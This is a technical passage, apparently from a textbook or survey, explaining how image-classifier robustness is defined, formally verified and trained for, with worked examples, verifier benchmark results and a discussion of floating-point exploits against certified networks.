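f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The network is certified at x if a person or program has produced a certificate, which is a proof that this condition holds. A network can be robust at x without anyone having proved it.

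To summarise a network's performance in one number, Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that a randomly drawn picture X, with correct label Y, meets two conditions at once:

robust accuracy = P( f(X) = Y and f is robust at X )

At ε = 0 every network is robust at every input, and robust accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, robust accuracy can fall but cannot rise.

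For most networks nobody can calculate robust accuracy exactly, but it can be bounded from below and above. Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a certificate, is a lower bound. The share of the same pictures that the network still classifies correctly after an attack is an upper bound, because the attack may have missed a change that would cause an error. Li and colleagues describe attack and proof as approaching the true value from opposite sides.

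Melis and colleagues report all of these figures for pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same design. They trained one network in each pair on attacked pictures, and the other with a method that also aims for certificates. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Training | ε | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked pictures | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
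| Also for certificates | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| On attacked pictures | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Also for certificates | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

In the last row, robust accuracy on the test pictures must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, so we know it to within one percentage point. In the row above, it could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.99%. The "about 0%" entries come from a short trial in which a verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, proved nothing for any of the first ten pictures. The verifier may have run out of time on pictures at which the network is robust.

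A certificate for one picture implies that the network is robust there. For a network as a whole, however, robustness and ease of certification are independent, as Brau and colleagues stress. The networks trained only on attacked pictures may well be robust at many inputs although almost nobody could prove it. Conversely, a classifier with a single layer can be easy to certify without being robust. In the earlier example, the stop sign has a margin of 3.1 and the classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.05. The weights add up to 153.6, so no change smaller than 3.1/153.6, or about 0.020, can alter the answer. The proof takes one division, but it covers only five brightness steps, and at ε = 8/255 the classifier is not robust at this picture.

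The names of these percentages can mislead. Bunzel, like much of the literature, uses "robust accuracy" for accuracy under AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 network in that survey scores 75.28% at ε = 8/255, which is an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst perturbations allowed, not a guaranteed minimum. The highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, for the same pictures and ε, is 40.39%.

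### A stable answer can be wrong

The definition of "robust at an input" compares the network's answers with one another, not with the correct label, so a network that answers "stop" to everything is robust at every input for every ε. If a network confidently classifies a stop sign as "speed limit 45", a certificate may prove that it will also classify every picture in the neighbourhood as "speed limit 45".

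This does little harm on a test set, because the labels are known and certified accuracy counts a certificate only when the network's answer is correct. Suppose the network classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures of signs correctly, and a verifier finds certificates for 600 of those 900 and for 30 of the 100 errors. Certified accuracy is then 60%, although 63% of the pictures have certificates.

A car on the road has no correct label to check its answer against. It could in principle compute a certificate for each new picture, but the certificate would show only that the answer is stable. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the correct answer while the network is in use, and that no existing method comes close. The car could not tell the 30 stable errors from the 600 stable correct answers.

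Some researchers define robustness so that the label must also be correct. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) calls this "astuteness" and argues that only this version matters when assessing a system's reliability.

### Rival definitions

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions of robustness that different training methods imply. The table adds the same-class definition. F(x) is the list of the network's outputs, y is the correct class, and p_y is the probability the network gives that class.

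| Definition | Condition for every x′ in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Same class | f(x′) = f(x) |
| Correct class ("classification robustness") | f(x′) = y |
| Confidently correct ("strong classification robustness") | p_y(x′) > η, for a chosen threshold η |
| Bounded change ("standard robustness") | ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ δ, for a chosen limit δ |
| Bounded rate of change ("Lipschitz robustness") | ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖, for a chosen constant L |

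The correct-class definition is equivalent to the same-class definition plus a correct answer on the original picture, because the original is in the neighbourhood. Li and colleagues and Melis and colleagues both use the correct-class definition, which they express as a requirement that the smallest margin in the neighbourhood be positive.

If η is above 0.5, a confidently correct network is also correct, because no other class can have a higher probability. With a lower threshold, it may not be. For example, a network could pass a threshold of 0.4 by giving the true class, "stop", 45%, but still answer wrongly because it gives "yield" 48%. A bounded rate of change also implies a bounded change, with δ = Lε. The reverse fails because outputs can jump sharply over a tiny distance and still stay within δ.

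Definitions based on classes and those based on the size of the change in output do not imply each other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous digit that a network labels a 7 with 51% probability. A small change to the image that lowers this to 49% turns the answer into a 9. The class has changed although the output has barely moved, which may be reasonable for such an unclear digit. Another small change to the image raises the probability from 51% to 91%, so the class stays the same but the network becomes far more certain. For a digit that starts at 85%, the two approaches usually agree.

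Their experiments show how much the choice of definition can matter. They trained small networks to distinguish ten kinds of German traffic sign and used a verifier, Marabou, to check 200 test pictures with ε = 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. One network, trained to limit its rate of change, satisfied the bounded-change definition on 97% of the pictures, the correct-class definition on 4.5%, and the bounded-rate definition, its own training goal, on none. The 97% is less impressive than it looks because δ was 10, on outputs that ran from −100 to 100. If the correct sign's output is only 5 higher than the next, the network can switch to the wrong sign without any output changing by 10.

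Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding the class-based definitions where possible. Those definitions assume that no picture in the data lies close to a genuine boundary between classes, and they may be impossible to satisfy when one does. The researchers also object to using the correct label in a training objective for robustness, because the objective then penalises a network that is stable but wrong, which mixes up robustness with accuracy. They concede that the class-based definition is the easiest to interpret. A limit on the rate of change, by contrast, compares differences in pixels with differences in outputs, and it is hard to say what a rate of 2 or 10 means for a picture.

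For a sign reader, the class-based definition is more useful because the car acts on the label. Few real signs are halfway between "stop" and "speed limit", although a dirty or distant one may be. A bound on the rate of change is still useful for proving that the label stays the same. Suppose no score can change by more than L per unit of change in the supremum norm. Within the neighbourhood, the winning score can fall by at most Lε and a rival can rise by at most Lε, so the label cannot change if the margin exceeds 2Lε. With a margin of 3.1 and L = 40, this holds for ε below 3.1/80, or nearly ten brightness steps. This is the supremum-norm case of a theorem that Brau and colleagues give for a family of norms.

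### Why no useful classifier is robust at every input

All of the percentages so far are for particular pictures. No classifier that gives more than one answer can be robust at every possible input, although that would be a simpler requirement.

Any picture that the network labels "stop" can be turned into any picture that it labels "yield" in 32 equal steps, none of which changes any value by more than 8/255, because no value differs by more than 1 between the two pictures. The label must change at one of these steps. The pictures before and after that step are within ε of each other but have different labels, so the network is robust at neither. The same argument works for any ε above zero, with more steps if ε is smaller. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call the requirement "unsatisfiable for any non-trivial classifier".

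Researchers usually ask for local robustness, which means robustness at each picture in a test set. The Vehicle tutorial, for instance, has the program report a separate result for each picture, because a network is unlikely to be robust at all of them. Failures near a decision boundary do no harm if the pictures there look like nothing on a road. But a certificate for one test picture covers only the box around that picture, and a new picture of the same sign will almost certainly lie outside it.

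A limit on how much the scores can change avoids this contradiction. Scores can shift gradually from "stop" to "yield", so a network can satisfy such a limit everywhere. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) studies a global property of this kind, with two parameters, ε and δ, that compares a network's outputs on pairs of inputs.

Leino and colleagues keep the classes and add an output, ⊥, meaning "cannot certify", which the network can give instead of a class. A network is globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class, or at least one of them receives ⊥. The regions for different classes are therefore separated by a strip at least ε wide where the network outputs ⊥.

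To build such a network, they start with an ordinary one and have it answer only where it is certifiably robust for ε/2. This radius is enough to ensure that if two inputs within ε of each other both receive a class, they receive the same one. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so the original network must give that point the same class as both inputs.

A bound on how fast the scores can change gives the network a quick way to decide when to abstain. For each rival class, the method adds to its score the most by which the winner's margin over it could shrink within the chosen radius. The highest of these sums becomes the score of ⊥. If no score changes by more than 40 per unit, and the radius is 4/255, the margin can shrink by at most 80 × 4/255, or about 1.25. The network therefore labels a stop sign with a margin of 3.1 but returns ⊥ for one with a margin of 1. The construction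 works for any norm in which such bounds are available, but Leino and colleagues tested it for Euclidean distance. On MNIST they achieved 63% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58, which is large enough to allow a change of about 14 brightness steps in every pixel at once.

A network that always abstains, returning ⊥ for every picture, is globally robust but useless, so a claim of global robustness means little without the share of ordinary pictures that the network labels correctly. An attacker may also be satisfied with making the network abstain. The guarantee rules out turning "stop" into "speed limit" with a small change, but a sign whose margin is only just large enough may still go from "stop" to no answer. A car with such a network needs a safe response when it gets no answer, perhaps relying on earlier frames or a map.

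Athavale and colleagues use the network's confidence to decide which inputs matter. An older version of their definition forbids any small change that turns a confident answer into a different one. They consider this too strict. Suppose a network is 95% sure that a picture shows a dog, and altering a few pixels makes it 60% sure of a cat. If the system rejects every answer below 80% confidence, the wrong answer has no effect. Their newer version therefore forbids only small changes that turn one confident answer into a different confident answer. This is the definition of Leino and colleagues applied to a network that abstains whenever its confidence is low.

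Proving such a property for a finished network is much harder than proving robustness at one picture, because the proof has to cover every pair of nearby inputs. According to Athavale and colleagues, the best earlier tool could handle networks with 15 ReLU units, while theirs handles 500 in a single layer or six layers of 50. Their networks take up to 561 input values, whereas one small colour picture has 3,072. The method of Leino and colleagues works on considerably larger networks because training keeps the network's rate of change low. Ordinary training doesn't keep it low, and the simple bounds for an ordinary network are usually so loose that the network would abstain on almost every input.

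## Proving the claim for one image

An ε-neighbourhood contains too many pictures to try them all, so an evaluator might attack the network by searching for a picture that changes its answer. If the attack finds one, anybody can confirm the result by running the network on that picture. If it finds none, the network may be robust there, or the attack may have missed one.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, tested a small network on a handwritten 8 with ε = 0.1. They attacked the network with projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes repeated steps along the gradient and returns to the neighbourhood whenever a step leaves it. After 200 steps and ten random restarts, the network still classified the worst picture the attack had found as an 8. An exhaustive search of the same neighbourhood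 found a picture that the network classified as a 2.

A proof has to cover every image in the neighbourhood at once. Programs called verifiers attempt this in several ways, which differ in how much they overestimate what an attacker can do and how long they take.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a "picture" with only two values, x₁ and x₂, and a network with two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

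h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

margin = h₂ − h₁ − 0.05

For the picture (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 0.5, so the margin is 0.25 and the answer is correct. How far can both values move before the margin can reach zero?

Close to this picture, both ReLUs receive positive numbers and pass them on unchanged. Verification researchers call a ReLU active when it does this and inactive when it outputs zero. When both are active, x₁ cancels out and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.55. An attacker reduces the margin most by lowering x₂ by ε, which leaves 0.25 − 2ε. The true limit is therefore ε = 0.125. At ε = 0.13 the attacker can choose (0.6, 0.27), where h₁ is 0.33, h₂ is 0.37 and the margin is −0.01.

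Fewer than 2% of the points in that neighbourhood are counterexamples, so a test with 20 random points would miss them all about two times in three.

### Why exact checking is hard

The formula 2x₂ − 0.55 holds only while both ReLUs are active, because each combination of active and inactive ReLUs has its own formula. For a single combination, finding the lowest margin is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But two ReLUs have four combinations, and n ReLUs have 2ⁿ, which is a 91-digit number when n is 300. In the worst case, a verifier has to solve a linear program for every combination, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out.

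In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that no method is likely to avoid this growth for every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them.

Their argument turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes "not C" as 1 − C. For a clause whose three parts have the values a, b and c, a ReLU computes

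y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results, and the total equals the number of clauses only when every clause is true. Extra ReLUs rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether some input reaches the full total could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

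In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. For instance, Katz and colleagues had assumed that if a counterexample exists, one can be written down briefly enough to check. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active and solve the linear program that remains. They also showed that the problem is as hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. It becomes tractable when the number of ReLUs is fixed, so the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs rather than the number of pixels.

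Even an approximate answer is hard to compute. According to Li and colleagues, no fast method can always certify even a fixed fraction of the largest ε for which a network is robust, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

These results concern the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. In one test, four verifiers solved all 100 random 3-SAT problems, which had up to 100 variables and were encoded as ReLU networks in much the way that Katz and colleagues describe.

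### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to account for a whole neighbourhood. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, layer by layer. In the small network, x₁ lies between 0.6 − ε and 0.6 + ε, and x₂ between 0.4 − ε and 0.4 + ε. The difference x₁ − x₂ is then at most 0.2 + 2ε, which limits h₁. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is at least 0.5 − 2ε, which limits h₂ from below. Subtracting the highest h₁ from the lowest h₂ gives

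margin ≥ (0.5 − 2ε) − (0.2 + 2ε) − 0.05 = 0.25 − 4ε

This method proves robustness for any ε below 0.0625, half the true limit. At ε = 0.1, its lower bound on the margin is −0.15, although the true lowest margin is 0.05. A negative bound means only that the method cannot determine whether the network is robust at that ε, not that a counterexample exists.

The loss comes from treating h₁ and h₂ as if an attacker could control them separately. h₁ is highest when x₁ is high, and h₂ is lowest when x₁ is low, but x₁ can't be both. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

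For larger networks, Gowal and colleagues track the centre μ and half-width r of each interval. A layer with weights W and constants b turns the centre into Wμ + b and the half-width into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. They then apply the ReLU to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Gowal and colleagues also avoid an unnecessary loss of precision at the end by bounding the margin directly instead of bounding each class score. Suppose the score for "stop" were h₂ + h₁ and the score for "yield" were 2h₁ + 0.05. The margin would be the same as before, but separate limits for the two scores would guarantee a margin of only 0.25 − 8ε for small ε, because they treat h₁ as low in the "stop" score and high in the "yield" score at the same time.

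Interval bounds are usually much too loose for a network trained in the ordinary way. They become useful when the network is trained to keep them tight.

### Linear bounds

A better method tracks how each value depends on the inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN, which works for ReLUs and several smoother functions. CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a straight line that bounds it, until the bound on the margin depends only on the inputs.

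At ε = 0.1, interval bounds show that x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, and that x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Neither can be negative, so both ReLUs are active throughout the neighbourhood and need no approximation. Working backwards through the network gives a margin of 2x₂ − 0.55, since the x₁ terms cancel. The lowest possible x₂ is 0.3, so the lowest margin is exactly 0.05, which is positive, and the network is certified.

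At ε = 0.12, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.04 and 0.44. The first ReLU may now be active or inactive, and researchers call it unstable. Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU, with lower limit l and upper limit u. The ReLU's output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two limits:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here the line is 0.917 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.04). Putting it in place of h₁ gives

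margin ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.587

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.48 and x₂ = 0.28, where it equals −0.01, so the proof narrowly fails. At that point h₁ is 0.20, but the line allows 0.22. The difference of 0.02 turns a true margin of 0.01 into a bound of −0.01. For this network, linear bounds can prove the claim up to an ε of about 0.117.

If an unstable ReLU adds to the margin, the method needs a line below the ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and a program can adjust α to get the best bound. A linear-programming solver can use the upper line and the lower ones together, but it is slow on large networks and hard to run on graphics processors. CROWN runs well on graphics processors and can be hundreds or thousands of times faster than the solver, according to *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

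### Branch and bound

When linear bounds fail because of an unstable ReLU, a verifier can split the neighbourhood into the part where the ReLU is active and the part where it is inactive. At ε = 0.12, the natural split is on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

If x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ and the margin is again 2x₂ − 0.55, which is at least 0.01 because x₂ is at least 0.28. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.55, which is at least 0.48 + 0.28 − 0.55 = 0.21. Every point in the neighbourhood belongs to one of these cases, so the margin is at least 0.01 everywhere and the network is robust.

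| Method | Lowest margin it can prove at ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.12 | At ε = 0.13 | Certifies for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.27 | 0.0625 |
| Linear bounds | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.117 |
| Branch and bound | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.125 |

At ε = 0.13, the lowest margin in the case where x₁ ≥ x₂ is −0.01. No approximation remains in that case, so the point where the minimum occurs is a real counterexample.

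With many unstable ReLUs, branch and bound computes a bound for each part, discards the parts where the bound is positive, and splits each remaining part on another ReLU. The method is complete because, once it has split on every unstable ReLU, each part is an exact linear problem. In the worst case it must still go through all 2ⁿ combinations, but it often discards large parts early, and choosing the next ReLU well saves much of the work. Katz and colleagues' verifier first solved the problem while ignoring the ReLUs, then corrected those whose values did not fit, and split only when corrections were not enough.

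The bound of 0.21 in the second case was lower than it needed to be. It used the point (0.48, 0.28), where x₁ − x₂ is positive, although that case contains only points where it is negative. Wang and colleagues found a cheap way to use this information. Because x₁ − x₂ is negative, adding any positive multiple β of it can only lower the margin, so the lowest value of

x₁ + x₂ − 0.55 + β(x₁ − x₂)

over the whole neighbourhood is still a valid bound. With β = 1 the expression becomes 2x₁ − 0.55, and its lowest value is 0.41, which is the best possible bound here. In a large network, a program searches for good values of β for all the splits, which lets it close many parts sooner and recognise combinations that no input can produce. The resulting verifier was up to a thousand times faster than earlier branch-and-bound verifiers based on linear programming. It became the core of α,β-CROWN, which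 takes its name from the two sets of adjustable numbers.

### Dividing the margin by a sensitivity limit

A bound on the margin's rate of change, known as a Lipschitz constant, can also certify the small network. Changing both inputs by at most ε moves the input of each ReLU by at most 2ε, and a ReLU never enlarges a change. The margin can therefore move by at most 4ε, which proves the network robust for ε below 0.25/4 = 0.0625. This result matches the interval bounds and is loose for the same reason. This network's margin actually never moves by more than 2ε, so the true limit is 0.25/2 = 0.125.

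Brau and colleagues explain that this method is attractive because the limit applies to every picture, so a developer computes it only once. After that, the developer gets the margin from an ordinary run of the network and the certificate from one division. The usual way to find the limit is to multiply the limits of the separate layers, which here means 2 × 2. The product is usually too large to be useful unless the network's design and training keep it small. Standard attention layers, which many newer image networks use, do not in general have such a limit.

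### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, has the network classify each one, and returns the most common class. If a large majority of noisy copies receive the label "stop", a slightly altered picture must also produce a majority for "stop", because the noisy copies of the two pictures largely overlap.

The standard version uses Gaussian noise of typical size σ in each pixel. If the winning class receives at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

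R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

Nobody can classify all possible noisy copies, so the program estimates p from a sample and the guarantee is probabilistic. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 copies, even if they all get the same label. Raising that bound to 0.999 takes about 6,900 copies and increases R by only a third. The guarantee covers the voting procedure, not the original network, so a car that relied on it would have to run the network hundreds of times for each picture.

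In return, the method works with any network, however large. Li and colleagues list it as the only approach in their survey that had reached full-size ImageNet photographs. But Gaussian noise works much better for Euclidean distance than for the supremum norm. A change of ε in each of d values has a Euclidean length of ε√d, so R = 0.58 guarantees only an ε of 0.58/√d. This is between two and three brightness steps for a CIFAR-10 picture and less than half a step for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

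### What verifiers could do in 2026

The 2026 competition gave thirteen verifiers a range of networks and questions, with a time limit for each question. A verifier solved a question if it correctly reported a proof or produced a working counterexample. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It ran on a rented machine with a single graphics card.

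| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Time limit per question | Questions | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 61.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 88.5% |
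| VGGNet16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 100% |

The aircraft networks, with 300 ReLUs each, are the ones Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. Before their work, dedicated tools could handle only 10 to 20 ReLUs in a single layer. Answering these questions originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three verifiers now solve all 186 questions within two minutes each.

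Difficulty depends on more than size. The vision transformers are tiny but contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it has only 18 questions, and some of them allow changes to only one pixel.

The percentages are not certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the organisers made the test harder by leaving out pictures that CROWN could certify without any splitting. SuperSimple, an intentionally simple entrant that combines a standard attack with linear bounds, proved nothing on these two tests, while α,β-CROWN found 127 and 139 proofs, which shows how much branch and bound adds. The CIFAR-100 networks were also trained with CROWN bounds, so similar results should not be expected for a network with ordinary training.

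Ladner and colleagues describe a separate test with six networks trained with methods designed to make certification possible. Its 60 questions deliberately included many that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to solve, even with 1,000 seconds for each. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

### Wrong verdicts

A proof about a network usually applies to exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the small network at ε = 0.12499999, the lowest margin is 0.00000002. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a real program could easily compute that margin as zero or less.

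Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to attack a complete verifier called MIPVerify. They gradually darkened a picture until the verifier could only just certify the network as robust in the picture's neighbourhood. They then found the point in that neighbourhood where the margin was smallest and made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixels. Some of these changes pushed the computed margin below zero, producing an adversarial example inside a neighbourhood that the verifier had certified. Different software for running the same network rounds differently, so a picture that one version misclassifies may be classified correctly by another.

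A natural camera picture is unlikely to fall so close to the limit by chance, but someone who can choose the input may put it there on purpose. Jia and Rinard argue that ad hoc fixes cannot solve the problem, and that a verifier has to allow for rounding both in its own calculations and in the software that runs the network. Networks that use only whole numbers would avoid the rounding problem.

Rounding can also cause large errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with two extremely small weights. Leino and colleagues' program rounded this network's sensitivity limit to zero. Dividing a margin by zero sensitivity gives an unlimited radius, so the program certified every answer against changes of any size. The paper's own program, which has a computer-checked proof of correctness, calculated a limit of about 7 × 10⁻¹²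 for the same network.

Ordinary programming mistakes are another source of error. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In the main part, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and a new tool, Agate, gave 955. Agate's developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. This is a different failure from certifying a network that is not robust. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 questions without an incorrect answer, although its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

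Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can usually refute a claimed proof only if some verifier finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions and α,β-CROWN for 123, but a program that always answered "robust" would have received the same score as ACT. The designers of that test warn that it may not expose faulty proofs, because they had removed the pictures for which they could find adversarial examples.

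Another test, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of its 60 questions and SuperSimple found none. The organisers want verifiers to eventually write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### From single pictures to a score

Running a verifier on a whole test set sorts the pictures into three groups. The network is certified and correct on some pictures, and wrong on others, either on the original or on a counterexample. On the rest, the verifier runs out of time. If the groups contain 54, 30 and 16 pictures out of 100, certified accuracy is 54%, and robust accuracy on these 100 pictures is between 54% and 70%. An attack that found only 25 of the 30 failures would give a higher upper limit of 75%.

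Gowal and colleagues cautiously count every unresolved picture as a failure, but this can mislead someone comparing networks. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks, one wider than the other, on all 10,000 test pictures with ε = 2/255. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each picture.

| Network | Certified accuracy | Unresolved | Highest possible robust accuracy |
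|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one could be more robust. The wider network's unresolved pictures alone account for more than 16 days of computing, if the program handled them one after another. A verifier may also time out because of how a network is written. The competition's ReluSplitter test rewrites networks to be harder to verify while computing exactly the same outputs.

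More computing time narrows the gap between the lower and upper limits. It does not reduce the sampling error, which arises because the test pictures are only a small sample of those the network might meet. If a share p of n randomly chosen pictures is certified, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the verifier certifies 54 pictures out of 100, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so it might certify anywhere from about 44% to 64% of similar pictures. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,500 pictures. These figures assume that the pictures are drawn independently from the conditions in which the car will drive. A hundred consecutive frames of the same stop sign contain much less information than pictures of a hundred different signs.

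The score also does not show whether the network is robust at the picture a car has just taken. The next camera frame almost always lies outside the neighbourhoods of the test pictures, so the car would need a new certificate for every frame. At 30 frames per second, it has 33 milliseconds for each, while complete verifiers can take seconds or minutes. Brau and colleagues consider even the faster, incomplete verifiers too slow. That leaves dividing by a sensitivity limit as the most practical option, but only for networks built to support it.

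## Training a network to be robust

Ordinary training produces networks that fail on nearly every attacked picture, and a verifier can only check a network after it has been trained. A developer who wants a robust network therefore has to change the training.

Robust training tries to lower the loss on the worst altered version of each training picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated this as a min–max problem:

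min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss function, and E is the average over pictures x and their labels y. The maximum inside the brackets is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change to the picture. The trainer chooses the weights that minimize the average of this loss. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

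If training brought the whole expression close to zero, the network would withstand nearly every permitted change to nearly every picture. But finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, and training would require finding it repeatedly for every picture as the weights change. All practical methods therefore replace the maximum with something quicker to compute.

Adversarial training uses the loss on a picture that an attack has found. That picture lies in the neighbourhood, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum. Certified training uses a bound that a fast verifier computes for the whole neighbourhood, and this cannot be lower than the maximum:

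L_adv ≤ worst loss ≤ L_ver

Adversarial training may therefore underestimate the damage an attacker could do, while certified training may overestimate it and penalise the network for damage that no attacker could cause.

The two-ReLU network from the previous section shows the difference at ε = 0.1. A common loss for two classes is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin.

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
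|---|---|---|
| On the original picture | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| On the worst picture in the neighbourhood | 0.05 | 0.668 |
| Interval bound for the neighbourhood | −0.15 | 0.771 |

A margin of zero gives a loss of 0.693. The loss on the worst picture is below that value, so the network is robust here, but the interval bound on the loss is above 0.693 and so doesn't prove it.

### Training on attacked pictures

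Mądry and colleagues attack every training picture with projected gradient descent before they use it. The attack starts from a random point in the neighbourhood. It then moves each pixel value by a fixed step s in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the neighbourhood:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(xₜ), y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss changes with each pixel value, and Π pulls values back into the allowed range. After a set number of steps, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the final picture, then moves to the next batch. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255.

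In the small network, near the picture (0.6, 0.4), only x₂ affects the margin. Starting from the original picture with steps of 0.025, the attack lowers x₂ to 0.3 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.275, outside the neighbourhood, so Π returns it to 0.3. The margin there is 0.05, so in this case the attack has found the true worst point and L_adv equals the worst loss.

Nobody can check this directly on a real network. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients would not find points with a much higher loss, though they acknowledged that isolated points like this could exist. Gowal and colleagues' handwritten 8, where the attack missed an error, is an example.

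Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives a theoretical reason for adjusting the weights on the attacked picture. It implies that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact worst picture provides a direction in which the worst loss falls. ReLU networks are not smooth, and the attack finds the worst picture only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still observed that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

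"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, a network of the same design reached 95.2% on ordinary pictures. RobustBench now lists a network from the paper at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack.

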